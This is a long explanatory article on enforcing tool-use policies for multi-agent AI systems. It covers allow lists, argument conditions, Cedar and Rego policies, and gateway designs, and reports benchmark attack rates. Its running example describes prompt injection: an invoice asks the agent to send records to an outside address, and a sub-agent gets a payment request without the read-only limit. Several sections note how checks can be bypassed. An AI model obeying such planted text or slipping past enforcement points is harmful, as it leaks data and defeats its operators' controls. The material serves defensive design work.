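# Enforcing tool-use policies and sub-agent permissions in multi-agent AI systems

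## Agents, tools and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and see their results. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like query a database, send mail, store files or browse the web. They let the model take actions such as overwriting a file or sending a payment, where it could otherwise only produce text for a person to use. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which actions the model may take. The field of computer security has worked on that problem since several people first shared one machine. Agents make it harder because they choose their requests as they run, based on text they have read, and strangers may have written some of that text.

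*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Among the tools counted, the share that act on the world rose over that period.

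### One tool call

A language model cannot open a database. It can produce a structured request, which other software may then carry out, and that request is the tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence for the company's Claude models. The application first sends the model a user's message together with a list of tools, each with a schema that fixes the shape of its arguments. The model replies with plain text or with a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call carries an identifier, the name of the tool and an input object that holds the arguments. A call to read some finance records might look like this:

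```
{ "id": "call_07",
  "name": "read_records",
  "input": { "folder": "finance/2026-Q3" } }
```

The proposed call has not yet affected any record, because "the model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The application (the host software) reads the name and arguments, runs the query with whatever credential it holds, and sends the output back to the model under the same identifier. The model then proposes another call or finishes its answer. The model receives the schema and the result but never the code behind the tool, so the database password can stay with the application.

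The natural time to check a tool call is after the model proposes it and before it runs. But Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search and code execution, and the application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished. Its developer can turn such a tool on or off, but can't stop an individual bad call.

### Agents that start other agents

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the orchestrator starts a sub-agent by making a tool call with a written instruction as an argument. The sub-agent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation. It makes its own tool calls, and the orchestrator receives only its final message. Sub-agents can start further sub-agents, so a single request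 may produce a tree of agents.

A restriction that the user mentions to the orchestrator reaches the sub-agent only if the orchestrator repeats it in the instruction. The sub-agent also gets every tool available to sub-agents unless the developer limits it to a specific list.

### Ana's report

Suppose that Ana, who works in a company's finance department, asks an orchestrator to summarise the third-quarter finance records, have a sub-agent check the figures, and email the result to her colleague Ben. Zhou and Zhang (2026) build their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, around a very similar workflow, in which an assistant drafts a report from approved records, delegates the review and delivers the result.

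Each action here involves four parties. Ana wants the result. The orchestrator chooses the action. The host application holds the credential, a service account that the IT department created for the orchestrator. The finance database or the mail service executes the request. In a conventional payroll program the first three roles are closely linked, since Ana logs in under her own name and clicks a button that does one preprogrammed thing. With the agent, the database receives a valid credential for the service account but may have no record that Ana asked for anything, let alone that she asked only about the third quarter. Surapani and colleagues add the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and issues its credentials, and whose rules may forbid something the user wants.

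A principal is a person, agent or service whose authority a system can identify and limit. Its scope is the set of resources and operations that it may use, with any conditions. In Ana's company the scopes are much wider than her request:

| Party | What it could reach | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | All finance records except payroll; her own mailbox | To read third-quarter records and send Ben one message |
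| Orchestrator, through the service account | Reading and writing all finance records, payroll included; mail to any address; starting sub-agents | To read third-quarter records, start one checker and send Ben one message |
| Checking sub-agent | Every tool that the orchestrator has, apart from starting sub-agents | To read third-quarter records and the draft |
| Finance database | Every record it stores | To return third-quarter records |
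| Mail service | Any recipient, inside or outside the company | To deliver one message to Ben |

The service account can read payroll data that Ana isn't allowed to see. The IT department wanted one account that would serve everyone in finance, and nobody intended it as a way around her limits.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The right-hand column of the table applies least privilege, the principle that a principal should hold only the authority its task needs. It is the best known of the eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations. For example, anyone investigating a leaked message can rule out the checking sub-agent if it cannot send mail.

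The principle is hard to apply to agents, because people use them for tasks whose steps they have not worked out. Surapani and colleagues observe that this tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as one of planning, because the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority. For instance, a correction to September's figures might sit in the fourth-quarter folder, and an orchestrator with a strict third-quarter scope would then give Ana a wrong total. Opening every folder in advance would fix the total but abandon the principle, so it is more sensible to let someone with the right authority widen the scope when the need appears.

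Complete mediation requires every protected action to pass through an enforcement point, which intercepts a call and lets it through only if the rules allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. A check on the orchestrator's mail tool achieves little if the orchestrator can also run code that opens its own network connection. Checking all of the orchestrator's calls is also inadequate if the checker's calls bypass the enforcement point. The requirement also applies over time. If Ana moves to another department at noon, a permission that the system looked up at nine o'clock should no longer open the finance records. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore distrusted designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check.

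### The confused deputy

Even when a system roughly follows both principles, the wrong person can still get the data. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

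It is hard to say which part was at fault. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to express which one it meant to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, without being able to keep its authority separate from theirs.

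Ana's orchestrator is in the same position as the compiler. If she asks it to add a breakdown of salaries by employee, it will send the query with the service account's credential, and the database will return payroll data that she could not have opened herself. Nobody has broken in, and Ana may not know that she has exceeded her own permissions.

The more worrying version involves somebody other than Ana. Suppose a supplier's invoice among the third-quarter records contains a sentence asking whoever processes it to send the full records to an outside address. If the orchestrator follows that instruction, the supplier has borrowed the company's authority. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar attack through a finance sub-agent. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices, an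 untrusted message asks for a payment or a transfer of data, and the orchestrator hands the request to the sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The service that handles the request receives a valid credential and carries it out. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that an untrusted message prompted the call.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the input separately from the command, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this remedy does not work for language models. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions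 and data. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness entirely. If he is right, the designer should assume that the orchestrator will sometimes follow instructions in the invoice, and should limit the consequences.

### A prompt is a request

The easiest remedy is to write the limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, such as "read only third-quarter records" and "email only Ben". This is worth doing, but the same model that reads the invoice also reads these limits, and it follows them only with some probability. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank some instructions above others reduces the number of unauthorised proposals, and they welcome it as a first filter. They reject relying on it alone because nobody can verify it against arbitrary hostile input and it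 leaves no record that anyone applied a rule.

Practitioners have reached the same position. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, who summarise it as "the model is never the control". Rittenhouse oversees security products, which may colour his advice a little, but Anthropic, which sells the model, gives developers much the same warning. Its documentation says that an instruction about when to start sub-agents "only steers Claude". It advises developers also to limit how deeply sub-agents nest, how many run at once and how much they spend. The surrounding software enforces these limits whatever the model decides. For Ana's checker, the equivalent would be a session that contains no mail tool, rather than just an instruction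 not to send mail.

### Four questions about one request

Discussions of agent security often confuse who an agent is with what it may do. If the orchestrator and the checker both connect through the service account, the database cannot tell them apart, and no rule can treat them differently. Giving each its own identity solves that problem but does not determine what each may do. A checker should not be allowed to edit the records even after it has proved its identity.

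The system must also determine whose authority the agent is using, which the compiler could not do. The orchestrator might properly read payroll for a payroll officer but not for Ana. To apply such a rule, the system needs the delegation chain, the ordered list of principals through which authority passed, here from Ana to the orchestrator to the checker. It also needs some assurance that authority did not grow at any step, a rule called attenuation.

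Permission to read data is separate from permission to use or share it afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called such limits "putting strings on information", and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems that could enforce such limits were rare in 1975, and incomplete. Ana may read the third-quarter records and may write to Ben, but that does not mean Ben may have the records. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about whole workflows, in which permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it. They also note that data can be released in less visible ways. If the orchestrator summarises the records with a hosted service instead of on the company's own machines, it has disclosed them to another party before anyone sends an email.

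### Deciding and enforcing

A policy is a set of rules that says which tool calls or delegations to allow, deny or send for approval. Security engineers usually split its application between two components. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, says that a policy engine decides whether to grant or deny access and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. The engine evaluates the rules without handling any data, while the enforcement point sits in the path of the call and doesn't need to evaluate them.

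Suppose the summary is ready and the orchestrator proposes a call to `send_email` with Ben as the recipient. The enforcement point intercepts the call before it reaches the mail service. It sends the policy engine a short description stating that the orchestrator, acting for Ana on the third-quarter task, is trying to send a message to Ben. The engine finds a rule that allows one message to Ben for this task and returns "allow". The enforcement point releases the call, the mail service delivers the message, and the orchestrator receives a confirmation as the call's result.

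Now suppose the orchestrator also mistakes the invoice's sentence for an instruction and proposes a second message to the outside address. The engine receives the same description with a different recipient. No rule permits it, so the engine returns "deny", the mail service never receives the call, and the orchestrator gets a refusal instead of a confirmation. Whoever wrote the rules did not have to mention the supplier or anticipate the trick. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a fail-safe default, in which access depends on a rule that permits it, and a forgotten case leads to a refusal that somebody soon notices. Rittenhouse and Johnson, in the guidance that Help Net Security describes, rank denying tool calls by default as the most important pattern in agent security.

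The engine can evaluate only the facts that the enforcement point supplies. If the description names the service account but leaves out Ana, the engine cannot apply a rule about Ana's payroll access. A rule that Ben may have the summary but not the raw records depends on where the text in the message body came from, which the engine cannot determine from the tool's name or the recipient.

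## How tool-use policies are written

The policy engine could refuse the email to the supplier's outside address because no rule permitted that recipient, but someone had to write the rule that permitted Ben. Such rules take several forms, which differ mainly in the facts they can use: the tool's name, the call's arguments, or the user, agent and resource involved.

### Lists of tools

An allow list names the tools that an agent may call, and the engine denies all others. The list for Ana's task would be short:

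```
allow: read_records, start_checker, send_email
```

A deny list names the forbidden tools and allows the rest. It is the riskier choice because it allows any tool that its author forgot or that a developer adds later.

The allow list lets the orchestrator email the supplier's address as well as Ben's, because both calls use `send_email`. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a set of policy tests in which every forbidden call uses a permitted tool, for example to make a transfer above the allowed amount. An allow list would catch none of these calls. OAuth, the standard that many web services use to give an application limited access to a user's account, has a similar problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth permission can let an agent make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob.

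### Conditions on arguments

A rule can separate Ben from the supplier if it can test the recipient. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system built on rules of this kind. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of one tool, conditions on that tool's arguments, and a fallback, which is what happens in place of a blocked call. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a text pattern, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". In a slightly simplified notation, Ana's email step needs two rules:

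```
allow  send_email when { to == "ben@company.example" }
forbid send_email when { not (to match "@company\.example$") },
       fallback: ask the user
```

When the orchestrator proposes an email, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. A message to the supplier meets the second rule, so Progent holds it back and asks Ana. A message to a colleague in sales meets neither rule, so Progent blocks it by default. The fallback can also stop the agent or return an error message. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used an error message containing the reason for the refusal, a reminder of the user's task and an instruction to try something else, so a blocked call did not have to end the task.

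These rules depend only on the call itself, so they can't let the orchestrator read payroll for a payroll officer but refuse the identical call for Ana. They also require somebody to know the values in advance. Ana might ask the orchestrator to send the summary to whoever approved September's correction, and that name appears only in the records.

### Rules that change during a task

Progent deals with unknown values by having a language model write the policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. The model writes the first version before the agent has read any untrusted data. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change without looking at the tool's result, which could contain an injected instruction. It reads the result and proposes new rules only if it decides that a change might be needed.

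An instruction in the invoice could still lead the model to add the supplier's address. Progent therefore compares the old and new versions of the policy before it applies a change. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new version P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing that P blocked. Any other change is an expansion. To compare the two, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Replacing Ben with another recipient is an expansion, even though the policy still allows only one recipient.

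Progent automatically applies policy changes that narrow the set of allowed tool calls and submits changes that expand it for approval. Between approvals, the set can only shrink, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The operator decides whether a person reviews the expansions or the software accepts or refuses them all.

An operator can also add fixed rules that Progent checks before those written for the task. A fixed ban on outside addresses would hold for every request in the finance department. However, the rules for a particular task also cannot withdraw a fixed permission.

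### Progent's test results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on two similar benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. AgentDojo plants instructions in the emails, web pages and bank records that an agent reads. Both benchmarks measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) later ran Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model.

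| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, software accepts every expansion | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy stays fixed | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the policy and each expansion | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, software accepts every expansion | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 6.8% | 0.5% |
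| ASB, software accepts every expansion | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo banking, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 5.6% |

Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion in their main tests to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about expansions had no effect and the 1.0% reflects the rules the model chose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the expansion. Shi and colleagues also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because no permission rule could stop them.

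Progent's developers report that utility held up on both benchmarks. When Yu and colleagues reran the evaluation, utility without attacks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks exploited two tasks in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so a policy written from the request cannot restrict the recipient. Yu and colleagues have a competing system and used only sixteen user tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but their explanation of the failures follows from how Progent writes its rules.

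### Rules about users and resources

To treat Ana and a payroll officer differently, a rule must refer to the person behind the call. Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules, can do this. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts tool calls and checks each one against the customer's policies. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a policy has an effect (permit or forbid), names the principal, action and resource it covers, and can add conditions on the tool's arguments or on the user's login token. With shortened names, Ana's email step looks like this:

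```
permit (
  principal == User::"ana",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Gateway::"finance"
)
when { context.input.to == "ben@company.example" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context.input.to like "*@company.example" };
```

The first policy lets Ana's agent write to Ben. The second stops everyone from sending mail outside the company. Cedar denies any request that no permit covers, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that an engine with no policies denies everything. A matching forbid overrides all permits. The security team can therefore write its ban without reading the finance department's rules, and a careless permit from finance can't undo it.

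Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, leaves more to the author. The calling program sends it structured data and gets back a decision. Its language, Rego, has neither a built-in default of denial nor a built-in rule that prohibitions win, so the author has to write both:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

permitted if {
    input.tool_name == "send_email"
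    input.user == "ana"
    input.arguments.to == "ben@company.example"
}

forbidden if {
    input.tool_name == "send_email"
    not endswith(input.arguments.to, "@company.example")
}
```

Without the first line, the engine would return no decision for a call that matches no rule, and the enforcement point would have no instruction to allow or block it. The Rego example in Agent Policy Specification's *Tool Call Policy*, a draft standard, likewise sets the default to "deny". The draft also lets a policy change a call before it runs, for instance by removing sensitive text from its arguments.

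AgentSpec organises its rules around events. *STAGE* (2026) describes a rule as a combination of a trigger, predicates (conditions that are true or false) and an enforcement action. For Ana, the trigger would be a proposed email, the predicate would test whether the recipient is someone other than Ben, and the action would stop the call.

A rule in any policy language can go wrong when a fact is missing. For example, the company's ban on emails that contain payroll data may not stop such an email if the description of the call omits where the text came from. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by preferring rules that block a call until a condition holds. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further, allowing a call only if at least one permit applies, every additional requirement holds, no ban applies, and the engine can evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

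The rules above for Ana's email cannot limit her to one message, because they treat a second email to Ben like the first. Such a limit requires a record of earlier events. Sankar and colleagues include conditions on past events in their rules. AWS supports such conditions through Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses them in the logic language Datalog. A policy engine also can't check whether the text for Ben is a fair summary. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes this point about Open Policy Agent, which can compare existing fields but cannot determine whether a code change satisfies a requirement written in prose.

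### Where the rules come from

Someone or something has to supply the content of a policy, and the three main sources call for different kinds of trust.

| Source of the rules | Information used | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes them | Knowledge of the tools and the organisation | The person's foresight, and that somebody will update the rules when the tools change |
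| A model compiles them from company documents before deployment | The documents and the tool descriptions | That the documents are complete and the translation keeps their meaning |
| A model derives them from each request | The request and some trusted context | The user's wording, the model's judgement, and the developer's choice of what counts as trusted |

The first two overlap. AWS lets developers write statements such as "Deny junior underwriters from approving decisions" and translates them into Cedar. Developers can then run the policies in AWS's log-only mode, which records each decision without enforcing it.

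### Compiling company documents

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that turns the written procedures many companies already have for their staff into code that checks tool calls. A model first matches passages of the document to tools. For example, one passage of an airline's policy sets the conditions for cancelling a flight and requires the customer's confirmation, so the model attaches both rules to the cancellation tool. It also writes example requests that comply with each rule and others that break it. A second model turns the examples into tests and writes a checking function for each rule, revising the code until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. If a check fails during a conversation, ToolGuard blocks the call and shows the agent which rule the call would have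 broken.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They used the 22 of its 50 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each ten times. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts when the policy was only in the prompt, and in 68.5% with the generated checks. The number of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from five to eleven. Reminding the agent of the policy before every action raised that number only to six, which suggests that enforcement made the difference. The test left out the 28 tasks in which the customer asks for nothing the policy forbids, so it didn't measure how often the checks would interfere with ordinary requests. ToolGuard also can't catch an agent that fails to make a call the policy requires.

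Accounts differ on whether the generated checks have access to the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the checks' inputs, and a rule about the customer's confirmation depends on it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) states that the checks lack this access and so cannot enforce such a rule. The published software may differ from the version Zwerdling and colleagues describe.

### Deriving rules from the request

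A company document doesn't help when Ana asks for something nobody anticipated. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request. A model writes the policy from the request, the tool documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and folder names. The model never receives the contents of emails or files, so an instruction in an invoice cannot influence the rules. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what patterns the arguments must match, and why.

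Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that barred only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that barred all changes. They also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy against deletion completed about as many tasks but did not block the forwarding. The results are encouraging, but the set of tasks was small and the researchers wrote it themselves. Conseca's isolation also means that it cannot predict what to allow when the user says "do what my manager's email asks".

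*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges existing permissions in a hierarchy and looks for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes the method as an optimisation over assigned costs, and notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether it has a single best answer. For example, the orchestrator might find Ben's address in Ana's mailbox or in the staff directory, and neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on costs that somebody had to assign. MiniScope also depends on how finely a service divides its permissions. If the mail service offers only "send mail", the smallest sufficient set still lets the orchestrator write to anyone.

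### Checking translated rules

A model that translates prose into rules can miss a requirement (a coverage failure) or write a rule that means something different from the prose (a faithfulness failure).

To measure coverage, Zwerdling and colleagues matched passages of the airline policy to its 14 tools by hand and compared the models' matches with their own. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were correct. Its combined score fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document, which is worrying because real company manuals are long. Yu and colleagues cite a similar imbalance for AgentSpec. About 96% of the rules that a model generated for embodied agents, such as robots, were correct, but they covered only 71% of what they should have. Omissions are harder to notice than incorrect rules because a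 missing rule never triggers a refusal. ToolGuard therefore includes a screen that shows a human reviewer which sentences of the document no rule covers.

Checking whether code is faithful to a written policy requires tests that don't come from the model that translated the policy into code, because a model that misreads a sentence may put the same mistake into both the code and its tests. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand. GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of them on average when the researchers had matched policy passages to tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had done the matching.

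Yu and colleagues found that many bad rules are easy to detect without a model. Their compiler produced 79 candidate rules for an airline and 53 for a shop. Simple checks against the list of tools rejected or repaired 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. In one case, "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool, including those needed to log in, until the user had logged in.

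Other errors appear only when the rules are applied. In a phone company's policy, the compiler mistranslated an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, producing a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. They describe the replay as a screening method, since it can test only recorded situations.

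Some systems use formal verification. One translates instructions into Cedar and uses Cedar's analyser to find rules that conflict or can never apply. Another, VeriGuard, proves that its policy code satisfies a formal contract, but each policy needs a correct contract. Sankar and colleagues prove that their engine applies its rules exactly as defined, but acknowledge that this guarantee is relative to human-reviewed rules.

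Rules that a model derives from a request get the least testing, because each one may be used for only one task. In an example from Tsai and Bagdasarian, the stated reason for a rule limits recipients to people on the user's list of work addresses, but the rule itself accepts any address at the company. They rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

### Can anyone write rules for open-ended tasks?

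Even if this approach works for airlines, a general assistant arguably has no fixed job to write rules for. Incomplete plans add to the difficulty, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that such an agent combines several systems, each of which may control access differently.

The reported effort of writing policies for fixed jobs is modest. Sankar and colleagues covered the 43 tools of a shop, an airline and a phone company with 45 rules in 583 lines. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Yu and colleagues prepared 34 reusable conditions for the same three domains. Tsai and Bagdasarian needed less than a day to add an email tool and part of a file system to Conseca. But none of the three teams reports how long it takes to review and maintain the rules, and the benchmark policies are shorter than most company manuals.

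On more varied tasks, policies that stop attacks can also greatly reduce utility. For DTap, another prompt-injection benchmark, Sankar and colleagues wrote one policy template for seven domains. It let agents read the customer's own records and public data but change nothing. The success rate of attacks made through the request itself fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues found that a correction that stopped the remaining attacks reduced utility from 57.1% to 14.3%. They trace most of the utility loss on AgentDojo to tasks in which the agent has to act on a name or address it finds by reading. A fixed rule cannot distinguish a recipient the user would want from one a stranger supplied.

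The objection therefore applies to permissions that depend on what the agent discovers, but not to fixed outer limits. A policy can ban email to outside addresses without anyone having to predict Ana's requests. Inside those limits, a model can draft narrow rules for each task and a person can approve the exceptions.

Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo expanded the policy, which suggests that approval requests need not overwhelm anyone. Getting people to judge those requests well is harder. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness in the test that reached 0%, and Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that users who tire of frequent confirmations grant too much. Surapani and colleagues want researchers to measure false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks a policy stops, but there is no agreed way to do this.

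## Checking a tool call before it runs

A rule about Ana's email has no effect until software intercepts a tool call and checks it against the rule. The software must identify the caller and determine what the call would do, and it must finish the check before the mail service acts.

### From proposal to result

Suppose the orchestrator proposes to email the summary to Ben. The enforcement point must first intercept the call. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall that does this by patching the libraries an application uses to call its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server for a decision.

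The enforcement point then identifies the caller. FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, takes a credential from the running session, such as a certificate or a login token, and its policy engine verifies it. The call's arguments aren't a safe source for the caller's identity, because the model writes them and an injected instruction could lead it to enter an identity with wider permissions. For Ana's email, the credential check would establish that the orchestrator is calling on her behalf.

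The next step is parsing, which turns the arguments into facts that a rule can test. A good rule can still fail if the arguments are parsed carelessly. For example, if the mail tool accepts several addresses in one field, a rule that only searches the field for Ben's address would allow a message that also goes to the supplier. AEGIS searches nested arguments for text down to 32 levels and flags the call as suspicious if it can't search all of them.

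The policy engine then allows the call, denies it or requires approval, in which case the enforcement point holds the call until a person decides. The system should also refuse the call if a fault occurs during the check, such as an expired login or a policy file that won't load. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the check by breaking it.

### Four places to put the check

Developers can put the check in the agent framework (the library that runs the agent's loop), in a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the tool's own service, or in the operating system. The location determines what information the check can use and what gaps it leaves.

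| Enforcement point | Facts it can use | Actions it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The conversation, the tool's name and its arguments | Anything done by code that doesn't go through the framework |
| Gateway | Each request and response that passes through it | Calls that take another route; what the agent writes in its final answer |
| The tool's own service | The exact record and operation, and the caller's credential | Misuse of a valid credential for the wrong person or task |
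| Operating system | The files, programs and network connections that the agent's process uses | Misuse of a connection or file that the process is allowed to use |

FORGE works in the framework, where it wraps the functions that start tools and two common Python libraries for web requests. This lets it check requests that a tool's own code makes, but it misses code that opens a basic network connection without those libraries. AEGIS likewise doesn't protect against calls that avoid its patched libraries. These gaps matter most for agents that can run code.

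A gateway runs separately from the agent and can hold the only copy of the database password, so code that bypasses the gateway has no credential for the database. But a gateway can apply rules only to the operations that its developers have mapped. Removing a tool from the list that the model receives also doesn't prevent its use if the tool still responds to calls.

The finance database receives every query, whichever route it took, so an agent can't bypass a check there. But the queries arrive under a service account, so the database can't tell that they are for Ana. If the company replaced that account with Ana's own login, the database could refuse her the payroll data. It would still allow queries for second-quarter records, because it has no information about her task.

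The operating system can confine a program to certain files and connections, whatever code the agent writes. But Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), called operating system concepts a coarse basis for least privilege that often forces designers to settle for approximations. For example, an operating system can block the mail service, but once it allows the connection, it can't readily tell an email to Ben from one to the supplier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes this kind of sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

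Combining them therefore makes sense. If the operating system blocks every network connection except the one to the gateway, a script that bypasses the framework still can't reach the mail service directly.

### A worked gateway

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) present a gateway design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work for Redpanda, a data company that has its own production version of the design, but they tested a simpler prototype, which they released with the paper.

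OBPE checks both the request on its way to the tool and the response on its way back. The check on the response matters because a permitted query can return data that the model shouldn't receive, such as the bank details in an invoice record. The gateway can narrow a query before it runs, and then drop records, remove fields or mask text in the result.

Two policies apply to each call. The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. An agent policy then narrows those limits for one agent. In Ana's company, the finance department might let agents read a set of fields F from the records that match a query q, up to n records at a time. The policy for her orchestrator might restrict the orchestrator to the third quarter, 100 records and the fields in a second set, G.

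| Part of the request | Owner policy alone | With the agent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Query | q | q and quarter = 2026-Q3 |
| Record limit | n | The smaller of n and 100 |
| Fields returned | F | F ∩ G, the fields in both sets |

Each of these operations can shrink the result but never enlarge it, and the order in which the engine reads the rules doesn't change the result. Decisions combine in the same way, and the strictest one applies. Let T(S) be the set of exchanges with the tool that owner policy S allows, and let T(S, A) be the set that remains once agent policy A also applies. Then T(S, A) ⊆ T(S), which is the same subset relation that Progent requires before it changes a task's rules without approval. A mistake in configuring the orchestrator therefore can't expose more than the finance department already permits.

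Millstone and colleagues prove these properties under five assumptions:

- The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, and every request and response passes through the gateway in a form that the rules can test.
- The gateway denies any call that the owner policy doesn't permit, and the policies stay fixed while it evaluates them.
- When the gateway joins two conditions in a query, the service applies both.
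- The gateway omits a field from an update only if the service then leaves the stored value alone, and it changes a number only in the direction that counts as stricter.
- Facts from outside the call come from a trusted source, and a held call doesn't reach the tool until an authorised person approves it.

The assumption about joined queries failed in their own tests. In 116 trials, a fault in the simulated service made it mishandle a joined query, and in 65 of those the fault broadened the filter. Excluding these trials hardly changed the overall results, but the fault shows that a guarantee about the gateway can depend on the software behind it. The gateway also needs a description of a tool's output before it can remove a field from that output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular servers supplied one.

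They tested the prototype on 71 tasks with simulated versions of the issue tracker Jira and the service-desk system ServiceNow. The agents used four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In some runs the agent had no rules about handling data, in some it had six rules in its prompt, and in others it had OBPE along with that prompt.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
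|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
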